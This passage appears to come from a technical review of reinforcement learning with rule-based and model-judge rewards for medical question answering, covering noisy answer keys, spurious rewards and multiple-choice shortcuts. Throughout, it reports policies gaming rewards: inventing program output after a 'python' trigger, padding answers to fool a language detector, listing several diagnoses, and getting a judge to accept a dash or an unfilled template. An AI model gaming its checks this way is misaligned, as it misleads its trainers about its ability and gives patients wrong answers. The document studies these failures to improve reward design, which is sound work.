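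Errors in the answer key are more harmful, because the same error recurs each time the question is used. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a mathematics dataset that earlier researchers had filled with wrong answers taken from a model's own mistakes. Those researchers had found that training on it worked surprisingly well, but faults in rule-based checking had contaminated their experiment. Of the supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were right, either because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form.

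With only the truly wrong answers left in the key, the trained model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on a correct key, and about the same as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. When 10% of the keys were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. By that measure, the roughly 3% of wrong answers that Saab and colleagues estimated for MedQA would barely change average accuracy, though the model would still learn those mistakes.

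Zhu and Kang also studied naturally occurring human errors. They took 600 examples of questions translated into database queries, found faults in 62% and corrected them by hand. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. Such errors come from ambiguous questions and incomplete references, so they resemble errors in medicine more closely than random flips do.

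If random errors only shrink the signal by a known factor, rescaling the update should undo them. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that needs only the false negative rate, which it estimates by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model. It raised one score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected answers because of their format. With wrong answer keys, however, Zhu and Kang found no benefit from correction, even when they supplied the true error rates. This is because corrections rely on the error rate, while the effect of systematic errors depends on their pattern, a distinction drawn in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers.

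### Errors that a policy can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gave the best demonstration of why the pattern of checking errors matters. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the answer, for example on a keyword or a format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

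The researchers used arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can grade every answer perfectly and they could then add errors of their choosing to the checker. They trained two models for 500 steps with each faulty checker and graded the results with the perfect one. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model answered correctly. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly.

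| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers containing a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

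The free word "python" did much more harm than "Certainly" because it changed how the policy wrote the rest of the answer. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Every answer now earned 1, so training no longer pushed the policy to improve, and accuracy levelled off. With "python", the policy wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the output, because it had no way to run code. Training reinforced that whole habit, and the policy lost its ability to do arithmetic.

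Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage, under perfect grading, of the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They ran the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Triggers that were common from the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but the first appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and the second in 5.9%. Rewarding the first produced a policy that repeated the prompt over and over and scored 0.02 out of 1. Rewarding the second had no visible effect, and the policy reached 0.89.

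None of this shows up in $J$ measured before training. A checker that wrongly accepts a rare word has a low false positive rate at first, so $J$ is close to 1. The false positive rate rises only after the policy starts using the word. In a comparison of tolerances, accepting wrong answers on both sides of the true value produced a plateau. Accepting them on only one side gave worse results, even though it meant strictly fewer errors, apparently because it pushed the policy towards answers that were always too high or always too low.

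The policies also learned to get around false negatives, which did far less damage. In one arithmetic test, the checker rejected every correct answer that a language detector classed as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and after a delay its accuracy rose as usual. OLMo kept to English but filled its responses with repeated words, which confused the detector, and it also went on to learn arithmetic. But a policy has no workaround if the checker rejects everything in a subject area, because it then gets no signal there and can't improve.

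Errors in less artificial checkers can do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some faulty programs through. Wrong programs did not become more common during training, which is what the theory predicts when $J$ is well above zero. But close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in particular tasks, so an average over all tasks hid them. At the other extreme, policies have gotten some model judges to approve empty answers (see the section on judges).

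Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. For free-text medical answers, a physician is the nearest thing to a perfect checker. Each step in these experiments used 256 answers, so physicians would have to grade 12,800 answers to check one step in ten over 500 steps.

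### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have a $J$ of zero and should teach a model nothing. Giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin toss raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points. Both methods did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families and made some of them worse.

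A habit the model already had seems to explain part of this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28.0% of the rest. Under random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. Accuracy also rose when Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". The same faulty reward ruined the arithmetic models, because in them writing code went with invented output rather than correct answers.

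Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the gain stops, whereas one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit. The random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel, and on balance they strengthen what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared and performance in single runs rose or fell by chance. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives this as its main explanation.

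Others think the model had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly found that wrong rewards raised the scores of Qwen3-8B on older benchmarks but not those of a Llama and an OLMo model. On this view, the training made it easier for the model to retrieve answers it had already seen.

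Neither account explains all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the most recent review of the dispute, mentions smaller gains on a newer test, LiveMathBench, that may come from better formatting or from abilities the model had but rarely used. Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, which weakens the result for wrong labels but does not affect the result for the coin toss. The cause is still unknown, but the studies agree that a strong model can improve on a familiar test under almost any reward.

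Many medical studies start from Qwen models and test on exam questions that have been public for years. In these studies, a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the reward was sound unless a control run with a random or format-only reward does clearly worse. Gulluk and colleagues included such a control in their experiments on radiology reports.

### What to expect with medical answers

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. None of the experiments above trains a policy on free-text diagnoses with a string-matching reward, so the predictions that follow are inferences from those experiments.

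The safest prediction is that the policy will narrow to the answer key's phrasing. If the checker rejects correct synonyms, the policy can avoid those false negatives by using the key's terms, which is much easier than switching to Chinese to avoid the rejection of English. Measured accuracy would then rise without any improvement in diagnosis. In the worked group, the checker accepts two answers out of eight. If the policy learned only to replace "heart attack" and "acute MI" with "myocardial infarction", its score would double.

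In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO narrows a policy's answers even with a perfect checker, concentrating on whichever correct kind was most likely at the start. With exact match, the key determines which kind of answer remains. The loss is small for synonyms, although a patient may understand "heart attack" better than the medical term, but it could matter more for treatments. A policy trained on a key that lists only nitrofurantoin for the pregnant woman's infection would gradually stop proposing cefalexin, and some patients can't take nitrofurantoin.

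A less certain prediction is that the policy will learn to guess short, common labels when it is unsure. Suppose a case has a 60% chance of being granulomatosis with polyangiitis and a 40% chance of being tuberculosis. The dataset's answer keys call the first disease "granulomatosis with polyangiitis", "GPA" or "Wegener's granulomatosis", each a third of the time, but always call the second "tuberculosis". Under strict exact match, any one name for the more likely disease earns an average reward of 0.2, while "tuberculosis" earns 0.4 because it is the only name for that disease in the keys. Zhang and colleagues suspected that exact match made Med-U1 overfit to short references, which fits this pattern, but they didn't test it.

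Containment removes that incentive but creates an incentive to list several answers. The policy could write all three names for the first disease and earn 0.6. It could then add "or tuberculosis" and earn full marks whichever disease the patient has. This exploitable false positive would be easy to find, because doctors' notes often list several possible diagnoses and a policy trained on such text will produce lists from the start.

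## Training only on questions that a rule can check

In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on free-text versions of medical exam questions and rewarded any answer that contained the reference. The model learned to put several answers in the box meant for its final one. Its accuracy, as graded by a language model told to penalise such lists, fell from 43.2% before training to 25.2% after it. A copy of the same model, trained on the multiple-choice versions with a reward for the correct letter, reached 46.3% on the free-text test.

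When a rule grades free-text answers poorly, the simplest remedy is to keep the rule but train the policy only on questions that the rule can grade reliably. In medicine, these are mostly multiple-choice exam questions and calculations with a numerical result.

### Exam questions with listed options

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model with no training in following instructions. They trained it for ten passes over the 10,178 MedQA questions, using Proximal Policy Optimization and the letter-matching reward described earlier. The model saw no worked solutions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model to output the correct letter directly.

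The two models did about equally well on MedQA's test questions. On 818 health questions from another exam collection, MMLU-Pro, the model trained by reinforcement learning was about 8 percentage points more accurate. That gap is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear because the fine-tuned model could only output a letter, while the other one wrote out its reasoning first. The gap could come from the training method, the written reasoning, or both. The paper reports no control run with random rewards, which would have been useful for a Qwen model given what Shao and colleagues found.

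Zhang and colleagues read the policy's responses during training and found two shortcuts. After learning the format, the policy often began its reasoning with a sentence like "The correct answer is C" and then justified that choice. Later it wrote its step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag, where the format did not call for any. By the end of training it had mostly moved the reasoning back inside the tags, but some responses still used shortcuts.

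Neither shortcut lowers the policy's reward. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising early answers, but the policy switched to other phrasings that gave the answer away. When they gave wrong letters a negative reward, accuracy fell slightly and early answers became more common. They suspect the cause is the list of options, which leaves so few possible answers that a policy can often pick the right one without reasoning towards it. The reasoning was also much shorter than in mathematics, and the policy never rechecked its work.

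This reward can still raise exam scores substantially. *Beyond Distillation* (2025) trained AlphaMed with rule-based rewards on multiple-choice questions alone. At the time, the model had the best results on six medical exam benchmarks, beating models first trained on worked solutions.

### Calculations with a tolerance

A program can write calculation questions as well as check the answers. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a training environment around hundreds of clinical formulas and scoring scales. To make a case, the program picks a formula, draws each input at random from its permitted range, writes the inputs with units as a patient description, and computes the answer. If the inputs give an invalid result, such as a division by zero, it draws new ones. Some prompts include the formula, and others require the policy to recall it.

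The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a tolerance of 1% for formulas. In the earlier kidney example, the correct answer is 35.33 mL/min, so any answer from 34.98 to 35.68 is accepted. A policy that misread the creatinine of 1.42 as 1.4 would get 35.83 and fail, but would pass under MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance. A narrow tolerance seems wise for training because accepting answers within 10% of the true value held back the arithmetic models of Egashira and colleagues.

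Computing the answers with a formula avoids most of the problems with answer keys. The key is right as long as the formula is coded correctly, and new cases are practically endless, so the policy can't memorise them.

Mao and colleagues generated 10,000 cases and trained two models with DAPO. On their own test, Qwen2.5-32B improved from 25.4% to 40.8%, passing a much larger model without this training, which scored 31.1%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved only from 13.1% to 15.6%. It was trained in Chinese, but its score on the English MedCalc-Bench also rose, from 9.7% to 11.5%. Mao and colleagues also highlight a gain from 16.7% to 20.0% on AIME24, a mathematics competition, but this is one problem out of 30, and the training data for this run included 17,000 mathematics questions.

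The larger model still got most of the test wrong, and the remaining difficulties include unit conversion, rules with several conditions, and understanding the context. The environment mostly leaves out the last of these. A generated case lists the inputs one after another, but a doctor has to find them in pages of notes and decide which weight or creatinine value to use.

### The case for keeping the rule

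Developers of large medical models have mostly kept rule-based rewards for some questions and used other rewards for the rest. In *Baichuan-M1* (2025), the Chinese company Baichuan describes using a rule-based reward for questions with verifiable answers and a learned reward model for questions whose answers are uncertain. The company says the main advantage of the rule-based reward is its high reliability. The learned model needed a carefully built set of expert preferences to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

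A rule can be reliably wrong, though, for example if it rejects "heart attack" every time because the reference words the diagnosis differently. Baichuan lists medical diagnosis among the verifiable questions because the true diagnosis can come from a textbook or a case history. But having a reference diagnosis doesn't ensure that a rule can recognise the same diagnosis in other words. The argument that rules are reliable is much stronger when the answers are letters or numbers.

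*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, still divides medical training tasks by the feedback available for them. Exam questions (with and without answer options) and diagnosis tasks have a reference answer, and the model is rewarded for matching it. Consultation has no single right response, so the reward comes from rubrics.

### Guessing and leaning on the options

GRPO can reinforce lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If a policy picks at random among four options, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, and so gets reinforced, is $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90%.

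Lucky guesses do limited harm, according to the theory in the previous section. If we count them as false positives, $J$ is 0.75 with four answer options and 0.83 with six, which weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it.

Using the options as clues is a more serious problem, because a policy can learn to do it. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) mentions earlier work in which models raised their scores by plugging each option into the problem and anchoring on the options. A doctor does something similar when ruling out candidates, but has to come up with them first.

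*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases, with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with the options and 57.0% without them, and every model did worse without them on all five sets of cases. The gap was widest on a set of public dermatology cases, where average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. On another dermatology set, even GPT-5-mini, which got every case right with the options, fell to 84.8% without them.

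Guessing can account for about half of the overall gap. If the models could produce 57% of the diagnoses without options and guessed the rest from four options, they would score about 68%. The other nine points presumably come from options that prompt the correct answer or that the models can eliminate. The free-text figure may also be too high. GPT-5-mini graded the answers that simple matching couldn't settle, and two resident physicians confirmed only 68.7% of a sample of the matches it had accepted.

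*ResidencyRL* (2026), a study of training in simulated clinics, separates the effect of providing answer options from the effect of making the model question the patient. Its base model chose the right diagnosis 94.2% of the time in the most structured multiple-choice format. Accuracy fell to 82.4% when the model had to take the history itself, then to 58.1% when it also had to name the diagnosis without a list, a drop about twice as large as the first.

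A multiple-choice test can rank existing models correctly and still be poor for training. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 23 models on questions about hospital discharge summaries, and their accuracy with answer options had a correlation of 0.948 with their accuracy without them. Multiple choice therefore seems to rank models well, at least when the answer is in a document they can read. But the models in such a comparison differ in size and general ability, which affect both scores, whereas a training run can raise one score through habits that don't help with the other.

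### When the model's own votes replace the key

A short list of options also causes problems when there is no answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning trains the policy on the test questions themselves, without labels. It samples many answers to each question, uses the most common one as the key, and rewards the answers that match it. This had worked well in mathematics.

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, tried this kind of training on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy of a single answer rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. But the accuracy of the majority vote did not improve, and the answers became much less varied, so training had mostly made the model's answers agree with each other.

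Fan and colleagues tested whether the medical subject matter or the multiple-choice format was responsible by making four-option versions of a set of competition mathematics problems. They kept the questions, model and training procedure the same. Accuracy climbed steadily with the free-form versions, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

Suppose, for example, that only one of eight sampled answers is right. In free form, two of the wrong answers might match while the other five all differ. Their shared answer is the most common, so it becomes the key. The two matching answers then wrongly earn 1 and the right answer wrongly earns 0, but the other five correctly earn 0, so five of the eight rewards are right. If the question instead has four options, the seven wrong answers must fall on three letters. If five fall on B and one on each of the other two, B becomes the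 key and only two of the eight rewards are right.

Fan and colleagues measure this protection as the share of correct rewards minus the share of correct keys. It was 0.246 in free form and 0.001 with four options. It would probably be weaker for free-text diagnoses than for mathematics, because synonyms would split the vote among right answers as well as wrong ones. Three correct answers, worded "heart attack", "acute MI" and "myocardial infarction", would lose to two answers of "pericarditis".

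The fix, called PROSE, replaces the vote with a score for the reasoning. A separate medical model with 8 billion parameters estimates the probability that each reasoning step is correct. The reward is the lowest of these estimates, or zero if the response has no readable answer. This raised Llama's average accuracy to 74.0%, the highest among the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models compared.

When Fan and colleagues rewarded the mean step score instead of the lowest, the reward climbed to nearly 1 while accuracy on MedQA fell 0.9 points below the untrained model's. A policy can raise the mean by adding trivial steps. For example, three steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67, and five more at 0.95 lift the average to 0.84, although the bad step is still there. The lowest score stays at 0.2 unless the policy improves the bad step or leaves it out, though Fan and colleagues write that it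 can rise only if the weakest step improves. In their runs, at least, the lowest-score reward levelled off at about 0.75 while accuracy rose.

"Bounding" in the paper's full title refers to two measured limits, not to a theorem. The first is that the protection vanishes, and the second is model size. PROSE beat the alternatives for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but for the model with 1.7 billion, sampling 16 answers and letting the grading model pick one scored higher on average than PROSE (63.3% against 61.4%).

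A policy trained on five-option MedQA questions also improved on other datasets. Its accuracy rose by 1.1 points on MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions, and by 6.6 points on DDXPlus, a set of diagnostic cases. It also rose by 9.4 points on four-option MedQA, but that gain is weak evidence of transfer because that version has the same exam questions with fewer options.

### The questions that drop out

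Restricting training to checkable questions changes the mix of questions the policy is trained on, though some of the losses are small. When the KMed team removed the options from MedQA's training questions, it used a language model to screen out questions that no longer worked. These included questions that depended on a missing image or ECG, asked for the exception or the least likely option, or had an answer that nobody could determine from the text. About 9,300 of the 10,178 questions were left. The screening kept doubtful cases, so some unsuitable questions probably remained.

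A rule can check many other questions if they list the answer options, but the list must leave out every good answer except one. A policy trained on the exam question about the pregnant woman learns that nitrofurantoin is a better choice than ciprofloxacin or doxycycline, which is useful, but it gets no practice in weighing nitrofurantoin against cefalexin, which isn't listed.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues measured how often a single answer key misses a good answer. They had a model write ranked lists of answers to 1,149 MedQA questions without options, then compared the lists with the valid alternatives that physicians had marked for Saab and colleagues. The original key matched 233 lists. Another 43 contained an answer that the physicians accepted but the key did not, so the key missed about one acceptable list in six. Both comparisons required exact wording, which probably explains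 the low totals.

Other tasks have no version that a rule can check. Checking a multiple-choice answer can't reward a policy for asking whether a patient is pregnant, telling her when to come back, or explaining a risk in words she understands. Whether training only on checkable questions is good enough therefore depends on how much learning from exams improves a policy's performance on these tasks.

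### From exams to free text

Taveekitworachai and colleagues ran the most direct test. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of exam questions for models that all started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model graded the free-text answers.

| Training | With options | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% |
| With options, reward for the letter | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| Free text, reward for containing the reference | 36.8% | 25.2% |
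| AlphaMed (with options) | 40.5% | 9.5% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised the free-text score by only 3 points. The 26-point gain on multiple-choice questions is misleading, because the untrained model scored so low that it must often have failed to give a readable letter. When the prompt asked for reasoning, the untrained model reached 31.2%. Much of what the model learned in training was evidently how to answer in the multiple-choice format.

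AlphaMed's result is harder to explain. AlphaMed started from the same model and trained on the same questions as the model in the second row, but it nearly lost the ability to answer without options. Asking it to reason first raised its free-text score to 24.5%. Taveekitworachai and colleagues point out that AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps and without their reward for correct formatting, but training their own model for longer or removing that reward changed little. Letter training sometimes ruins free-text answers, and nobody yet knows why it does so in some models and not others.

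Some evidence suggests that it helps to train first on questions a rule can check. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues continued training AlphaMed on free text with the same faulty containment reward, its score rose from 9.5% to 38.4%, while the original Qwen model had ended at 25.2% under that reward. When they trained for ranked lists, several other models produced lists of more than 700 items on average, but AlphaMed did not. Rui and colleagues also got better results on medical images when closed-ended questions came first. Still, the Qwen model scored 43.2% before any medical training, so AlphaMed's second stage recovered only part of the accuracy lost in the first.

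A short free-text answer to an exam question is still very different from a consultation. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) tested three medical models of about 7 billion parameters, including AlphaMed and HuatuoGPT-o1, on the hardest part of HealthBench. All three scored 0 overall. They got 45% to 47% of the points for communication but only 6% to 9% for accuracy. The paper attributes these results to training data that consisted mostly of structured questions and contained little about gathering information over several turns or warning patients what to watch for. But HealthBench deducts points for errors and reports negative scores as 0, so the overall scores don't show whether exam training made these models worse at consultation or just failed to make them better.

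High exam scores are also a poor guide to how a model handles disagreement. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, the medical model Med42-70B got 78.7% of MedQA cases right with answer options and 56.4% without. After a message saying that experienced clinicians favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, its accuracy was 17.5%.

The best evidence for transfer comes from *RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model only to diagnose rare diseases from hospital records. The model's score on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, rose from 0.291 to 0.303. In one task, a woman with chest tightness had a troponin level that was rising but still normal. The original model advised sending her home, and the trained one advised a third blood test. The average gain is small, especially compared with the improvement in diagnosis, where the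 main version of the model went from 0.334 to 0.516. The result also doesn't really show the effect of rule-based rewards, because exact match made up only a fifth of the reward and a language model's judgements made up more than half.

Training for consultation can lower exam scores. The KMed team cites ConRub-Med, where training with rubrics raised a model's score on the hard part of HealthBench from 9.46 to 33.17 but lowered its accuracy on the exam questions of MedXpertQA from 22.41% to 17.55%. The team saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned its own base model on consultations, even with multiple-choice questions mixed in. It therefore trained a separate specialist model for each kind of task, then taught a single model to imitate them all. With its optional reasoning mode off, that model's score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 22.95 to 41.87, and its accuracy did not fall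 on any of four multiple-choice exams.

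## Model judges that compare an answer with the reference

To train on free-text answers directly, developers need a check that accepts "heart attack" when the reference is "myocardial infarction". They usually use a model judge, a second language model that compares the policy's answer with the reference answer and outputs whether they agree. Even a small model can often do this, because comparing two short texts is much easier than diagnosing the patient.

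### What the judge reads and what it costs

Chen and colleagues used a very simple judge for HuatuoGPT-o1. GPT-4o receives the policy's response and the reference answer, with instructions to output "True" if the response is correct and "False" if it isn't. A program converts that word into a reward, and the rest of the training loop stays the same.

This prompt leaves out the question. Often that makes no difference, but whether "NSTEMI" is acceptable when the reference is "myocardial infarction" depends on the question, so the judge needs to see it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a study of checkers for mathematics, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) left the question out when they used general-purpose models as judges, to keep them from overthinking the comparison. They included it for judges trained specifically to check answers.

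Developers also choose how much of the response the judge reads. *MediX-R1* (Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), which deals with questions about medical images, gives the judge only the text between the answer tags. The reasoning before that text therefore has no direct effect on the verdict, just as under a string rule.

The main drawback of a model judge is the computation it needs, because it has to run once for every sampled answer. Two passes over the 51,335 training questions of MediX-R1, with five answers to each, require about half a million verdicts. Mullappilly and colleagues kept this manageable by running a 4-billion-parameter judge on their own hardware, and the whole training run took about 25 hours on eight GPUs. Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-MED*, paid to use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead. They list the cost of such models as a limitation and say it makes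 the work harder to reproduce.

Even a perfect judge of this kind corrects only checker errors, so it would still reject cefalexin for the pregnant woman's infection.

### The HuatuoGPT-o1 recipe

Chen and colleagues started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA. They dropped questions that were short, that three small models all answered correctly, that asked for the incorrect option, or that had no single clear answer. GPT-4o then rewrote each remaining question without its options and gave it a short reference answer. This left 40,000 questions, about one in five.

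They used half of these to produce examples of reasoning. GPT-4o answered each question, and the judge checked the answer. When the judge rejected an answer, GPT-4o revised its reasoning with a randomly chosen strategy, such as returning to an earlier step or trying a new approach. Once the judge accepted an answer, GPT-4o rewrote all its steps, including the mistaken ones, as one continuous train of thought for the policy to imitate.

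A false negative is unusually harmful at this stage because the revision prompt states that someone has manually reviewed the conclusion and found it false. If the judge wrongly rejects "long-standing SVT", GPT-4o has to argue against a correct diagnosis. If the search later produces wording that the judge accepts, the policy learns to imitate that argument. Such cases should be rare with GPT-4o as the judge, given its accuracy in the 200-case test, but they would have been common with exact match.

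The other half of the questions were used for reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization. A response received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it, 0.1 if the judge rejected it, and 0 if it had no reasoning before the answer. The 0.1 reinforces reasoning on questions the policy can't yet answer, since a wrong answer would otherwise receive 0 with or without reasoning.

The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of test questions.

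| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama 3.1) | 55.4 | 70.3 |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 73.4 |

Reinforcement learning helped more when the policy had learned to reason at length. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, it added 3.6 points after training on the long examples, 2.6 after training on simple reasoning, and 1.1 after training on answers alone.

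All seven tests have fixed answer options. This makes the gains more credible in one respect, because the policy couldn't have achieved them by learning which answers GPT-4o tends to accept. But the tests therefore don't measure free-text answers, which the judge was meant to reward.

Chen and colleagues compared three training algorithms with the same judge and report no run with exact match as the reward, so their paper doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a judge instead of a rule. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from a study that Gupta and Joshi describe. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On HuatuoGPT-o1's questions, exact match is in the lower accuracy range and GPT-4o is in the higher one. However, the same thresholds may not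 apply to string rules, because they err mostly by rejecting correct answers, which usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones.

### Scores in place of verdicts

A judge can also give partial credit. Onyame and colleagues built CURE-MED, a set of models that answer medical questions in 13 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. For open-ended questions, GPT-4.1 reads the question, the answer and the reference, and returns a score between 0 and 1. An answer that reaches the right conclusion by clinically valid reasoning can earn partial credit even if its wording differs from the reference. They kept exact match for closed-ended questions.

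The total reward also includes two simple checks, that the response follows the required format and that it is in the language of the question. The language check matters more with a judge, because a judge compares meanings and may well accept the French "infarctus du myocarde" when the reference is in English.

As with similarity scores, partial credit makes GRPO update the policy even when every answer in a group is wrong. If a judge gives four wrong answers 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it were the only correct answer. That helps if the fourth answer is closer to the truth, for example because it names the right organ. But if the judge's scores vary by 0.1 between equally wrong answers, the update reinforces noise.

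Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.0% to 54.4%, and that of the other four sizes by 1.8 to 5.4 points. The fine-tuning before it contributed much more, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 29.6% to 50.0%. GPT-4o graded these results, so the test judge was at least a different model from the training judge. The ablations vary the fine-tuning and the order of the languages but not the form of the score, so they can't show whether partial credit helped.

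In *GEMeX-ThinkVG*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on questions about chest X-rays. Their judge, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, receives the reference and the policy's answer as if they came from two competing assistants, and rates each from 1 to 10. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the two ratings differ by less than 2, and 0 otherwise.

Comparing a judge's ratings of the answer and the reference measures whether they are about equally good, not whether they agree. A fluent but wrong answer rated 8 passes if the reference is rated 9. Because the rule uses the absolute difference between the ratings, it also penalises an answer for being better than the reference, so an answer rated 10 fails if a terse reference is rated 7.

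### MediX-R1

Mullappilly and colleagues compared a judge with string matching and embedding similarity in the same training setup, which makes MediX-R1 the most useful medical test of these rewards. The policy first names the type of image, such as an X-ray or a microscope slide, then reasons, and finally gives a short answer between tags. The full reward is

$$r = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5175\,R_{\text{judge}} + 0.3375\,R_{\text{embed}} + 0.045\,R_{\text{modality}}$$

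and each part is either 0 or 1. The judge is Qwen3-4B, which compares the answer with the reference and returns yes or no. The embedding part is 1 if the cosine similarity between the answer and the reference is at least 0.8, according to a model trained on medical text. The last part is 1 if the policy names the right type of image.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL with several versions of this reward, all of which included the format part, and tested the resulting models on 11 sets of text-only questions and six sets with images. Scores range from 0 to 1.

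| Reward | Text-only tests | Image tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.570 |
| String matching | 0.660 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.640 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Judge | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
| Judge and embedding | 0.686 | 0.410 | 0.589 |
| Full reward | 0.687 | 0.431 | 0.597 |

Training with string matching made the model slightly worse overall. The model improved a little on image questions, the only kind in the training data, but lost more on text questions. Training with the judge alone worked better than string matching but hardly improved on the starting model. In *How reinforcement learning can help medical AI systems reason like a doctor* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university behind the project, Mullappilly recalls that with both rewards combined, "our model actually started to learn".

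The single rewards failed partly because the policy learned to get credit without answering the question. For a question about what a white arrow was pointing to, the reference was "Renal artery". The policy answered with a dash, and the embedding part gave it full credit. In another case, the reference was "Lung", and the policy wrote that the largest organ in the picture was "[insert your answer here based on the medical reasoning provided above]". The judge, Qwen3-4B, marked this unfilled template as correct.

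Combining the rewards reduces the benefit of such tricks but doesn't eliminate it. If the template fools the judge but not the embedding model, and the format and image type are right, it gets a reward of 0.66, compared with 1 for a fully credited answer and 0.145 for an ordinary wrong one. If the other four answers in its group are ordinary wrong ones, the template gets an advantage of +2, just as a correct answer would. If one of the four is correct, the template still gets about +0.69.

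Under the full reward, a policy that always wrote the template would average 0.66 if the judge accepted it every time. A policy that wrote real answers would have to get about 60% of them right to match that average. If the judge were the only reward besides format, it would have to get all of them right to match the template. The full reward therefore favours real answers much more, but the starting model scored only 0.376 on image questions, well short of 60%. In practice the judge doesn't accept every template, and the full reward produced a smoother training curve than the single rewards did.

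Mullappilly and colleagues also describe setting the embedding part to 0 for answers that are very short or mostly punctuation, and penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point. The code in their appendix implements only some of the filtering. It gives 0 to any one-character answer, which stops the bare dash, but two dashes would still reach the embedding model. It also applies the length test before comparing the answer with the reference, so a policy that correctly answers "2" when asked how many lesions the image shows gets 0 from both the judge and the embedding part.

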